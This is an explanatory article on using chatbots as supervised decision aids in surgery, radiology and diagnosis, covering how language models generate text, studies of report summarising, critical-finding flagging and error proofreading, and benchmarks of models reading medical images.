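# Chatbots as supervised decision aids in surgery, radiology and diagnosis

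## What supervised use means and the argument for it

Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text, and then trained further to follow instructions. A chatbot is an LLM that people use through conversation, either a general product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or one built for clinicians. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, physicians have used chatbots to restructure radiology reports, draft readings of scans, prepare for operations and suggest diagnoses. The usual view in medicine is that a chatbot may serve as a decision aid, informing the clinician who makes the decision, and that it should be supervised. Supervision means that a clinician qualified in the task reviews the output, and can change or reject it, before it affects the patient.

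### How a chatbot produces an answer

An LLM writes one small piece of text at a time. *Technische Grundlagen großer Sprachmodelle* (Blüthgen, 2025), a German introduction for radiologists, explains the steps. The program cuts the input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and gives each token a long list of numbers, with similar lists for tokens with similar meanings. An attention mechanism then computes which other words in the text are relevant to each word, so that "fracture" can relate to a bone in one report and to a broken surgical wire in another. The program uses the results to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

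Because the program draws tokens at random, the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours likely tokens, and Blüthgen recommends a low temperature for radiology reports. Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Decoding large language models for radiology* that small changes in a prompt, the text a user types in, can also lead to completely different output.

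Training usually has three stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in text from the internet, books and other sources, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers when the prediction is wrong. Developers then train the model on example dialogues that people have selected for quality. Finally, human raters rank several answers to the same question, and the developers tune the model towards the kind they prefer. Most of this training rewards text that is likely or that raters like, even though such text can be false.

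Blüthgen uses a chest CT report to show how a false detail arises. The model correctly writes "in the right lower lobe" and continues with "there is". A finding normally follows these words, so "a mass" becomes more probable, and then a size, say 3.5 cm, even if the scan shows no mass. The program computes each next word from the text so far, including any words it has invented. Content that the source material does not support is usually called hallucination, or more plainly fabrication.

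Newer models often write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical LLMs, traces this approach to the o1 series, which OpenAI trained to reason at length instead of relying on users to ask for it. A clinician can check the written steps, but the model generates them token by token, as it does the answer, so an early mistake can carry through to the conclusion.

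### Images, retrieved documents and the older detectors

A multimodal model takes images as well as text. Its image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes together with the tokens of the question. *From large language models to multimodal AI* distinguishes such systems from models that only match images with texts, which can find a similar case or assign a label but cannot write a report.

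In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a trusted collection, such as a hospital's guidelines, and adds the passages it finds to the clinician's question. The model then composes an answer from both. Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, using 100 invented consultations about iodinated contrast media, the agents that make vessels and organs stand out on a CT scan. Their model was small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. Retrieval reduced the share of its answers containing fabrications from 8% to zero. For a three-year-old weighing 15 kg, the model gave a total dose of 5 to 10 mL without retrieval and a weight-based dose of 22.5 to 30 mL with it.

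That is a real gain for a weak model, but a single radiologist judged the answers, and three larger commercial models fabricated nothing in the same cases without retrieval. Retrieval also doesn't always help. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites a comparison on antibiotics for preventing heart infection in which retrieval lowered the accuracy of two of three models and left the third's roughly unchanged.

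Radiology departments had AI long before chatbots. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) counted 1,430 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised from 1995 to the end of 2025. Radiology accounted for 614 of the 792 authorisations from 2023 to 2025. A typical image detector does one job, such as flagging suspected bleeding on a head CT or outlining a nodule, so a tester can list in advance every way it can be wrong. A chatbot answers whatever someone asks in free prose, and it can name the wrong side of the body, omit a finding or compare the scan with an earlier one that never took place. This breadth makes chatbots useful, but it also makes them hard to test and complicates their legal status.

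### The work, and how many physicians use AI for it

In radiology, a technologist takes the images, a radiologist reads them and writes a report, and the physician who ordered the scan acts on the report. A chatbot can work from the text of the report alone. Vahdati and colleagues give the example of a head CT report that describes a skull fracture and blood in several places. When asked whether there is bleeding inside the skull and of what type, the model outputs "Yes, subarachnoid hemorrhage". Anyone who can read the report can check that answer in seconds. A multimodal model can also draft the reading itself, but a radiologist who checks that draft properly has to look at the images about as carefully as if there were no draft.

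The surgeon plans an operation, often with an anaesthetist and other specialists. They use the patient's history, laboratory results and scans to decide whether to operate, which method to use and what precautions to take. A chatbot can summarise the record, propose options or explain the procedure to the patient. The surgeon has no single document to check a proposed plan against.

Diagnosis means working out which disease explains a patient's symptoms, history and test results. The physician talks to the patient, examines them, orders tests and keeps a list of possible diseases, called the differential diagnosis. A chatbot usually gets the physician's written summary of the case, so its suggestions depend on what the physician noticed and chose to include.

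The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of responding US physicians had at least one AI tool in their practice early in the year, compared with 48% in 2024. The headline figure of 81% includes another 9% who were unsure what their practice offers. These figures cover AI of every kind, including translation and billing software. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, and 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis.

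Company figures are higher. The company behind OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, said that about 65% of US doctors used it in April 2026, across almost 27 million clinical encounters, according to NBC News' *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool* (2026). Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* notes that the service is free to doctors and carries pharmaceutical advertising. Use appeared lower in Britain, at least a year earlier. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, a January 2025 survey of 1,005 British general practitioners, found that a quarter used generative AI in their clinical work. Of those, 27% used it to suggest a differential diagnosis, or roughly 7% of all respondents.

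### Four ways of using the tool

In supervised use, a clinician qualified in the task asks the chatbot a question, reads the answer and decides what to do. The need for a qualified reader matters in teaching hospitals. A 2026 New York Times story in the Miami Herald describes an overnight shift at Mount Sinai in New York, where two medical students and a resident consulted OpenEvidence within seconds of meeting a puzzling patient. The students could not supervise the chatbot themselves, so the supervision had to come from Nicholas Gavin, the experienced emergency physician on the shift.

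In draft and sign-off, the model writes a first version and the clinician edits and signs it. This counts as supervised if the clinician compares the draft with the images or the record. A radiologist who reads only the draft and signs it because it is fluent has met the formal requirement without supervising the model. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes this an easy mistake.

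When clinicians use the model for a second opinion, they reach a judgement first, then look at the model's answer and decide whether to change anything. This is also supervised use, and it gives clinicians an independent view to compare with the output. It saves the least time, because they still do all the original work.

In the remaining arrangement, the model acts and a person audits later. For example, a chatbot might answer patients' messages by itself while a physician reads a sample at the end of each month. This is not supervised use, because patients receive the advice before a physician reviews it. An audit can still uncover a fault and protect later patients.

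Some uses fall between these. When software moves a scan with a suspected bleed to the top of the reading list, a radiologist still reads every scan, but nobody reviews the new order before it takes effect, and the patients further down wait longer.

### Where the position comes from

The idea that chatbots would assist surgeons and not replace them appeared within weeks of OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In *The use of ChatGPT and other large language models in surgical science*, Janssen, Kazemier and Besselink (2023) wrote on 24 March that such models could be valuable by "augmenting, not replacing, human expertise". Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2023) gave a fuller statement of the idea on 11 April in *The potential impact of ChatGPT/GPT-4 on surgery*, a letter to the *International Journal of Surgery* that covered the whole course of an operation.

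Before surgery, they wrote, the system could combine the patient's history, laboratory findings and images into a personalised plan, help simulate the procedure, and answer the patient's questions. During surgery it could show anatomical structures and steps, monitor vital signs, guide local doctors in regions with few resources, and write the operative record. Afterwards it could help with monitoring, pain management, rehabilitation and follow-up. They concluded that GPT-4 was unlikely to "topple the profession of surgeons" because it lacked a surgeon's experience, fine motor skills and ability to handle unexpected complications.

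Almost all of this was conjecture. Cheng and colleagues tried one clinical prompt, asking which questions would check that patients understand the risks of an appendicitis operation, and judged the answer "clear and professional". Several uses on their list, such as outlining tumours on a scan or tracking vital signs, require specialised software that a chatbot might at most be connected to. Ten months later, Bektaş, Pereira and colleagues reported in *ChatGPT in surgery* (2024) that no study had yet used GPT-4 in the operating room.

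The letter's argument that a tool cannot replace a surgeon also leaves open how a surgeon should check it. Janssen and colleagues had asked authors to verify a model's text before using it, but mainly with scientific writing in mind. Weng, Zheng and colleagues made the demand explicit for clinical use in *A commentary on 'Re: Is ChatGPT a qualified thoracic surgeon assistant?'* (2023), calling it imperative that LLMs work under the oversight of experienced physicians. They also noted that GPT-4 can answer the same question both correctly and incorrectly, and advised researchers to ask each question several times. Bektaş and colleagues added that the surgeon must take responsibility for any mistake the chatbot influenced, though a few lines later they treated it as an open question whether clinicians should be fully accountable.

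### The argument in four premises

Put together, these positions make an argument:

1. The tool improves some clinical work.
2. It makes errors that matter and does not reliably flag them.
3. A qualified clinician's check catches enough of those errors.
4. A person must answer for the decision.

Therefore, clinicians should use the tool only under supervision.

The argument for supervised use has to include a claim of benefit, because without one the simplest safe policy is not to use the tool. That claim has to hold for each task separately. For example, Vahdati and colleagues cite a study in which surgeons judged more accurately whether a pancreatic tumour could be removed when they read reports that ChatGPT had structured. That finding does not support using a chatbot to read the scan itself.

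The claim about errors is partly about how easy they are to notice. Janssen and colleagues mention that an LLM might recommend churros, the fried pastry, as surgical instruments, an error any surgeon would notice. The contrast dose for the three-year-old is more worrying because it looks like an ordinary dose and the model's answer gave no indication that it might be wrong.

Whether the check works is where the argument is most exposed, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose the model is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewing clinician corrects a share *c* of the wrong outputs, the catch rate, and changes a share *h* of the right outputs into wrong ones, which are harmful reversals. After review the share of wrong results is

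*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*h*.

If a model errs in 10% of cases, and the reviewing clinician corrects 60% of its errors but wrongly changes 2% of its correct outputs, review lowers the error rate from 10% to 5.8%. If the model improves until it errs in only 2% of cases and the clinician performs as before, review raises the error rate from 2% to about 2.8%. A check that is well worth having with a weak model can therefore do harm with a strong one, unless the reviewers improve too. Supervised use should also be compared with the clinician working alone. If that clinician errs in 5% of cases, the 5.8% in the first example is worse than using no tool, even though review cut the model's error rate by over two fifths. These calculations count all errors equally, but catching one missed haemorrhage may be worth many needless edits.

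The need for answerability, unlike the other premises, doesn't depend on how accurate the model is. Even if a model never erred, patients and courts would want someone who can explain the decision and bear the consequences. But that someone could be a hospital or a developer. Answerability justifies having a clinician review each output only if the review is effective.

### How studies measure a tool

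Tests of these premises mostly use a few measures. For example, a panel of experts might find a collapsed lung in 20 of 100 chest X-rays, and a tool might flag 24 of the 100.

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool flags it | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Tool does not flag it | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all X-rays on which the tool is right, 16 + 72 out of 100, or 88%. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real cases that the tool finds, 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy lungs that it does not flag, 72 of 80, or 90%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, 16 of 24, or 67%.

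Accuracy alone can make a useless tool look good. One that never flagged anything would score 80% here and miss every collapsed lung. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The tool flags 24% of the X-rays and the panel flags 20%, so if their decisions were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.80, or 65.6%, of the X-rays. Kappa takes the actual agreement, 88%, and divides the part above that level by the maximum possible: (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or about 0.65. A value of 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what a tool that never flagged anything would score. Researchers also use kappa to compare two human readers.

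Precision depends heavily on how common the condition is. If only 20 of 1,000 X-rays showed a collapsed lung, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, and precision would drop to 14%. All these measures assume that each output is either right or wrong. For a free-text report, graders first have to agree on what counts as one error and how serious it is.

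## Restructuring, summarising and checking radiology reports

Some radiology tasks begin after a radiologist has read the scan and written down the findings, and the model works only on the text. It might sort free prose into the fixed fields of a structured report, condense several reports into one or look for mistakes. The surgeons who judged pancreatic tumours better from GPT-4's structured reports also saved time, according to MDedge's *Can ChatGPT Improve Pancreatic Cancer Synoptic Reports?*

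Restructuring, summarising or checking a report is easier to supervise than reading the scan itself, because the reviewer can compare the output with the original report. If the output includes "mass in the left frontal lobe", the reviewer can look for a supporting sentence in the report, and if there is none, the finding is fabricated. Omissions take more effort to find, since the reviewer has to check that each important finding in the report appears in the output.

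Summaries of longer sources take more effort to check. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of LLMs in Radiology*, published by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), John Mongan, who chairs its AI committee, considers models ready to draft the impression, the short conclusion of a report, because the radiologist has just dictated the findings and can easily spot what is missing or invented. He says errors in summaries of many notes are not easy or efficient to find, and he expected those tools to need another year or two.

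### Summaries of a patient's course

Patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, have repeated MRI scans, and their doctors have to piece together the course of the disease from successive reports. Laukamp, Terzis and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 for this task in *Monitoring Patients with Glioblastoma by Using a Large Language Model*. They took the five latest MRI reports of each of 75 patients at four German university hospitals and entered each patient's set into the chatbot's web page. They asked for a summary of the disease's course, an update on the tumour's current status, and code to draw the course as a graph. They gave GPT-4 no images or example summaries.

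Carey reports in *GPT-4 can assist in management of glioblastoma patients* that, by expert consensus, GPT-4 represented the patient's course adequately in 68 of 75 cases (91%). It gave the necessary information adequately in 71 cases and the medical history in 67. Twelve patients had relevant incidental findings, which GPT-4 covered adequately for ten. The raters gave the summaries a median score of 4 for quality and 3 for usefulness.

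They also judged that none of the summaries would have had negative consequences, but with only 75 patients, the true rate of harmful summaries could still be as high as about 4%. A physician who checks a summary against all five reports has to read everything the summary could have spared them. The tool therefore saves time only if the reader already knows the patient or checks selectively, for instance by comparing the latest status with the latest report.

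### The clinical history that a radiologist reads first

A physician who orders a scan also writes a short clinical history, which tells the radiologist what to look for. *Assessing Completeness of Clinical Histories Accompanying Imaging Orders* (Larson, 2025) used an LLM to examine 48,942 of these histories and found that only 26.2% contained all five expected elements. A systematic review cited in *Initial Insights Into an Institutional Secure Large Language Model* links incomplete clinical information to less accurate reports.

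In 2025, Rajesh Bhayana and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested whether GPT-4 could write the clinical history from the patient's record. According to RSNA's *LLMs Improve Clinical Histories for Radiologists*, they randomly chose 207 patients who had CT scans at a Canadian cancer centre. A team from several specialties picked ten items that a good history should cover, such as the primary cancer, treatment and acute symptoms. The researchers refined their prompt on seven patients and tested it on the other 200.

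AuntMinnie's *Can LLMs help improve oncologic imaging interpretation* reports that GPT-4's histories named the primary cancer in 99.5% of cases, against 89.5% for the physicians' originals. They included relevant surgery in 61% of cases, against 12% for the originals. Radiologists preferred GPT-4's version for interpreting the scan in 89% of cases and the original in 5%. They had no significant preference when choosing the scanning protocol. Bhayana thinks a one-line history may suit them better for that job, which is quick and repetitive.

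*Radiologically Relevant Clinical History Summarization with Large Language Models*, published by Serapio, Chen and colleagues in August 2026, reported a larger comparison. Twenty radiologists rated histories written by models and by the ordering clinicians for 241 examinations in San Francisco. Each model had received the clinician's text and the patient's ten most recent notes, according to AuntMinnie's *Can LLMs fill the communication gap with referring clinicians?* The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, got the top mark for comprehensiveness in 37% of ratings, while the clinicians' histories got it in under 7%. For factual accuracy the difference was smaller, 68% against 50%.

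So the models' main advantage is that their histories include more. The comparison also favoured the models because they could build on what the clinician had already written. Both studies measured what radiologists thought of the histories, but neither tested whether radiologists who read them find more disease, a gap that an editorial on the 2026 study also points out.

A radiologist who wants a summary because there is no time to read the notes is poorly placed to notice mistakes in it. If the model invents an operation, the radiologist may mistake a real abnormality for a surgical scar. In an editorial on the Toronto study, Neda Tavakoli and Daniel Kim propose linking each extracted detail to the original note, so that a radiologist could check a doubtful statement in seconds. The links would not help with omissions, because only details included in the summary would have them.

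### Flagging critical findings

A critical finding is one that the treating physician needs to hear about urgently. The radiologist should call the physician, but on a busy day the message can arrive late. An LLM could read every finished report and flag those that need action.

*Report Shows GPT-4 Can Detect, Classify Critical Findings in Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2025) describes a test of GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral-7B by Ish Talati and colleagues at Stanford. They used 252 reports from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, and 180 chest X-ray reports from CheXpert Plus. People first sorted the findings into true critical findings, known or expected ones, and equivocal ones. The distinction matters because a bleed that the ward has been treating for a week doesn't need an urgent call. Prompts that always included the same five worked examples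 gave the best results.

Precision and recall are easier to judge as numbers of reports, so the table applies the study's scores for true critical findings to 1,000 reports, assuming that 100 of them contain such a finding.

| Model and test set | Precision | Recall | Critical reports found | Critical reports missed | False alarms | Reports without a flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
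| GPT-4, MIMIC-III | 90.1% | 86.9% | 87 | 13 | 10 | 903 |
| Mistral-7B, MIMIC-III | 75.6% | 77.4% | 77 | 23 | 25 | 898 |
| GPT-4, chest X-rays | 82.6% | 98.3% | 98 | 2 | 21 | 881 |
| Mistral-7B, chest X-rays | 75.0% | 93.1% | 93 | 7 | 31 | 876 |

A reviewer can dismiss GPT-4's ten false alarms in the first row by reading the 97 flagged reports, which takes about an hour and a half at a minute each. Finding the 13 misses means reading all 903 reports without a flag, about one in 70 of which contains a miss. At the same pace, that takes 15 hours. No department would do this, so in practice nobody checks the reports that GPT-4 doesn't flag.

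A miss by the tool leaves the patient no worse off if radiologists keep calling about urgent findings as they always have, because the flags are then an extra check. But if radiologists start waiting for a flag before they call, the 13 patients are worse off than they would have been without the tool.

The table also probably understates the number of false alarms. Researchers often enrich their test sets with critical findings, which makes precision higher than it would be in a hospital. Suppose that 30% of the MIMIC-III test reports had a critical finding. GPT-4's scores would then mean that it wrongly flagged about 4% of the reports without one. In 1,000 reports with 100 critical ones, that rate would produce 37 false alarms instead of 10.

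*Out-of-the-box LLMs flag critical radiology findings* lists two more limits of the study: the models had no clinical context beyond the report, and nobody measured whether the flags affected patient outcomes. Later, in October 2026, *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation* described similar sorting on a larger scale for research, with an LLM classifying 9,622 radiology reports by whether they mentioned strokes, masses and other abnormalities. On 471 manually checked cases, its accuracy ranged from 96.6% to 99.2%, depending on the abnormality. Recognising that a report mentions a stroke is easier than judging whether the treating physician already knows about it.

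### Proofreading

In proofreading, the model flags possible errors in the radiologist's report, and the radiologist accepts or rejects each alert. Typical errors are "left" written for "right", centimetres written for millimetres, and a missing "no" that turns "no fracture" into "fracture".

In a study summarised in RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), Roman Gertz and colleagues in Cologne inserted 150 errors into 100 of 200 reports and asked GPT-4 and six radiologists to find them. GPT-4 found 82.7%, the two senior radiologists averaged 89.3%, and the two attending physicians and two residents averaged 80%. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds and cost 3 cents per report, while the fastest radiologist took 25.1 seconds.

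Half of those reports contained an error, far more than in ordinary practice, where precision will therefore be lower. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of GPT-4 on 10,000 real reports in which only 6% of its alerts were right. Radiologists soon learn to ignore alerts that are so often wrong.

Kim and colleagues tried to fix this by splitting the task into three steps. A small model first removes headers, technical notes and other irrelevant text. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3, then lists possible errors and, in a separate request, re-examines each one against the whole report. On 1,000 real reports, this method flagged 88, compared with 192 for a single prompt, and precision rose from 6% to 16%. The 88 alerts included 14 real errors. The human reviewers read only the flagged reports, so nobody knows how many errors the system missed.

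Results from 2026 are much better, at least in China. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 95,582 real reports from a hospital in Kunming, 4.6% of which contained an error. They first compared five models on 10,000 of the reports, and Alibaba's Qwen3 outperformed GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the full set, Qwen3 caught 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of its alerts were right. Errors were more common in Kunming than in the American reports, which raises precision, but that explains only part of the improvement. At the 1.4% rate of confirmed errors that Kim and colleagues found, Qwen3's sensitivity and specificity would still give a precision of about 70%.

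These figures call for some caution. The two senior radiologists who defined the right answers agreed much less well before they discussed their differences. Their positive agreement, the overlap between the reports that each marked as faulty, was 79%. Qwen3 was also weaker on errors that require some interpretation. A quarter of the contradictions it reported between the findings and the impression were false. Wang and colleagues also had three radiologists look for errors, and they put 45% to 67% of the errors in the right category, compared with 96% for Qwen3. But the radiologists got no credit for spotting an error if they put it in the wrong category, and they did not have the images they would consult at work.

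Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, show that GPT-4 has fallen well behind other models. Of the errors that radiologists in Wenzhou had made and later corrected, GPT-4 found 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85% and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 89%. In a smaller comparison, DeepSeek-R1 found 83%, about as many as the radiologists, with a false-positive rate of 3%. The test may favour DeepSeek-R1 because the researchers had used it to suggest possible errors when they compiled the answer key, though a senior radiologist made the final decisions. They propose that the model should only highlight an error and suggest a correction, which the radiologist would accept, change or reject before signing.

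Performance on emergency reports looks less impressive. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-R1 on 800 real emergency reports from Guangzhou. It found 117 true errors, but 43% of its alerts were false. In an earlier stage that used inserted errors, adding six example reports to the prompt raised the detection rate from 61% to 84%, so how a hospital sets up the model can matter as much as which model it chooses.

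In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) tested the two models with a plain prompt that contained no examples. They made four faulty versions of each of 256 radiology reports, 1,024 in all, and GPT-4.1 recognised only two thirds of these as faulty. It did best on unsuitable recommendations, such as an urgent CT scan after a normal chest X-ray. In MRI reports it missed half of the findings that the researchers had moved to the wrong place in the body. Across all the reports it missed nearly 60% of the physically impossible statements, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain, which any radiologist would notice. Every report in the test contained an error, so the study didn't measure how often the models would raise false alarms. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a better prompt might have helped, but a hospital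 that simply pastes its reports into a chatbot is using a similar setup.

Hospitals may not need a large model to check reports for errors. Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, trained a small language model on about 25,000 cancer reports from Oxford. PET/CT combines a map of the body's sugar use with a CT scan, and its reports are long. The researchers altered the conclusions of some reports to contradict the findings, for example by changing the side or the severity. The small model caught more of these errors than Llama 3.3, the best of the large models that were prompted but not trained on the task. It also wrongly flagged only 5.8% of the correct reports, compared with 14.2% for Llama 3.3. When the researchers trained Llama 3.3 on the task as well, it performed as well as the small model, so training mattered more than size. RSNA's *Fine-Tuned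 LLMs Boost Error Detection* describes a similar result for chest X-ray reports, in which a model with extra training beat GPT-4.

### Mistakes that the text cannot reveal

In all of these uses, a faithful output repeats any mistake in the original report. If the radiologist overlooked a nodule, it will be missing from the structured report, the summary and the list of critical findings. A reviewer who compares the output with the report won't notice the omission, because the comparison only shows whether the model copied correctly. A tidy structured report may even make the surgeon less inclined to look at the scan.

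Proofreading has the same limitation. If a report mentions a lesion only once and puts it on the wrong side, nothing else in the text contradicts it. Wang and colleagues counted only errors that a reader can identify from the text, and they state that their model could not detect whether the radiologist had overlooked or misread something. Zhou and colleagues excluded reports whose errors could be confirmed only by rechecking the images. The high detection rates in both studies therefore don't cover the errors that worry radiologists most.

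The same problem affects teaching tools. Verdone, Cardall and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting*, had GPT-4o compare residents' drafts of breast imaging reports with their seniors' final versions. GPT-4o agreed with the consensus of four experienced radiologists in 90.5% of cases on whether a resident had omitted or added a key finding. But the study treated the senior's report as correct without rechecking the images, so a resident who saw something the senior missed would have been marked wrong.

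A checker needs some evidence from the image to do better, though the gain may be small for left-right errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a study of 898 flagged reports in which a checker called ATARI was 97.4% accurate with the text alone and 98.3% accurate when it could also query the image, a difference of about eight reports. The image matters more for overlooked findings, because the text may contain no clue to them.

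*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) describes RAD-LINTER, a tool that checks reports against the X-rays. An older kind of image detector scores each chest X-ray for nine abnormalities, and a small language model compares the scores with the report. If the score for fluid around the lungs is high but the report doesn't mention any, RAD-LINTER flags the report.

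To make sure that the model used both sources, they built their test from groups of four report-score pairs. One report might describe atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and another rule it out. They paired each report once with a high score for atelectasis and once with a low one, both taken from other patients' X-rays. Two of the four pairs agree and two conflict, so a checker that used only the report, or only the scores, would get half of them right. RAD-LINTER got 98.5% right, and a simpler program that searched for keywords and negations got 80.5%.

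These figures measure how well RAD-LINTER identifies disagreements between the report and the detector, not which of the two is right. Someone has to look at the X-ray to find out whether the detector scored a healthy lung too high or the radiologist missed the fluid.

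## Reading images and drafting reports from them

When a multimodal model reads a scan, it makes the finding itself, so a radiologist can check its answer only by looking at the images.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini accept an image along with a question. Report-drafting systems are trained on large collections of scans paired with radiologists' reports, and a hospital can connect them to its reporting software so that a draft is ready when the radiologist opens the scan. Researchers have mostly tested the chatbots on difficult exam cases and the drafting systems on ordinary hospital work, so a chatbot's exam score is a poor guide to how well a drafting system will perform in a busy department.

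### How much the image contributes

In October 2023, soon after OpenAI added image input to ChatGPT, Zhu, Mou and colleagues tested the new model, GPT-4V, on 87 questions with radiological images from practice material for the US medical licensing exam (*Step into the era of large multimodal models*, 2024). They left out the multiple-choice options, asked each question three times and counted it as right if at least two of the answers were right. GPT-4V got 67 questions right (77%). When the researchers removed the patient's history and kept only the image, age and sex, it got 17 right (19.5%).

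The drop in GPT-4V's score doesn't prove that it was reading the history and hardly using the image, because many images alone are not enough for anyone to make a diagnosis. A hazy patch in the lung can be pneumonia or fluid from a failing heart, and radiologists also rely on the history to tell them apart. Zhu and colleagues didn't give the shortened questions to radiologists, so nobody knows how far their scores would have fallen.

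Removing the image instead of the history tests more directly whether the image helps. GPT-4V did significantly worse with the history alone than with both, so the image contributed something. The 77% is still very weak evidence of how well the model reads images, since a good exam candidate can often guess the disease from the history and then find it in the picture.

Zhu and colleagues also gave GPT-4V 100 chest X-rays without patient histories. It flagged 65% of the abnormal ones and correctly passed 89% of the normal ones, but it had trouble naming the disease. It sometimes mistook the normal gas bubble in the stomach for an abnormality. In a harder set of cases from the journal *Radiology*, one patient had a fragment of a slipped disc that had moved within the spinal canal. In all three attempts, GPT-4V diagnosed an abscess, which, unlike a disc fragment, needs antibiotics. Repeating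 the question, as some researchers advise, would not have exposed this mistake, because the answers agreed.

More recent evidence also suggests that models are worse at interpreting images than at reasoning from someone else's description of them. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an August 2026 study of chest imaging in which a model's accuracy rose from 27% to 76% when it was given descriptions written by experts. So the model had enough medical knowledge to get most cases right once someone had put the findings into words. But the descriptions supply part of the answer, because an expert who writes "a thick-walled cavity in the right upper lobe" has already decided which of the many shadows on the image matters. This makes a chatbot more useful to radiologists after they have looked at the scan than as a replacement for doing so.

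Models also have this weakness outside medicine. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered at least 96% correctly on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

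### Radiology's Last Exam

Comparing chatbots with radiologists on images alone requires cases that an expert can solve without the patient's history. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), from Ashoka University in India, collected 50 such cases. Each was an X-ray, CT or MRI image, and two radiologists confirmed that it pointed clearly to one diagnosis. Chatbots and radiologists got one point for the exact diagnosis and half a point for a partly correct one.

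Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% accuracy and four trainees 45%. The best chatbot, GPT-5, scored 30%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so GPT-5 would presumably do better on a typical day's scans. But the test was also easier than real work in one way, because a CT scan can have hundreds of slices and someone had already picked out the image that showed the disease. The prompt also required a single diagnosis with no statement of uncertainty, so a model had to guess when it had no basis for a diagnosis.

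Two months after the first results came out, the same group ran the test on Google's new Gemini 3 Pro (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). The model scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three automated runs. One case it solved was an appendicitis for which GPT-5 had alternated between Crohn's disease and a bowel folded into itself, then answered with the folded bowel. Gemini 3 Pro located the swollen appendix, described the inflamed fat around it and ruled out five similar conditions.

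The claim that Gemini 3 Pro overtook the trainees is less secure than the title suggests. In the original paper, the trainees scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. Weighted by the number of cases, the average is 56%, not the overall figure of 45%. If 56% is right, Gemini 3 Pro only matched the trainees. Either way, it was still at least 26 points behind the radiologists, though the best chatbot score had risen by more than 20 points in about three months.

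### When a wrong answer costs points

Version 2.0 of the exam, from mid-2026, has 200 cases and lets the reader say "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports the results for 16 models. Each model had to rate its confidence in every diagnosis from 0 to 4. A right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number of points, and "I don't know" scores zero.

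The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. The table shows how three imaginary readers would score if they gave each of their diagnoses with full confidence and answered "I don't know" in the remaining cases.

| Reader | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Raw accuracy | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Sometimes declines | 100 | 40 | 60 | 50% | 600 |
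| Often declines | 90 | 10 | 100 | 45% | 800 |

The reader with the lowest accuracy wins easily. If a reader has a probability *p* of being right, a fully confident answer earns on average

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points.

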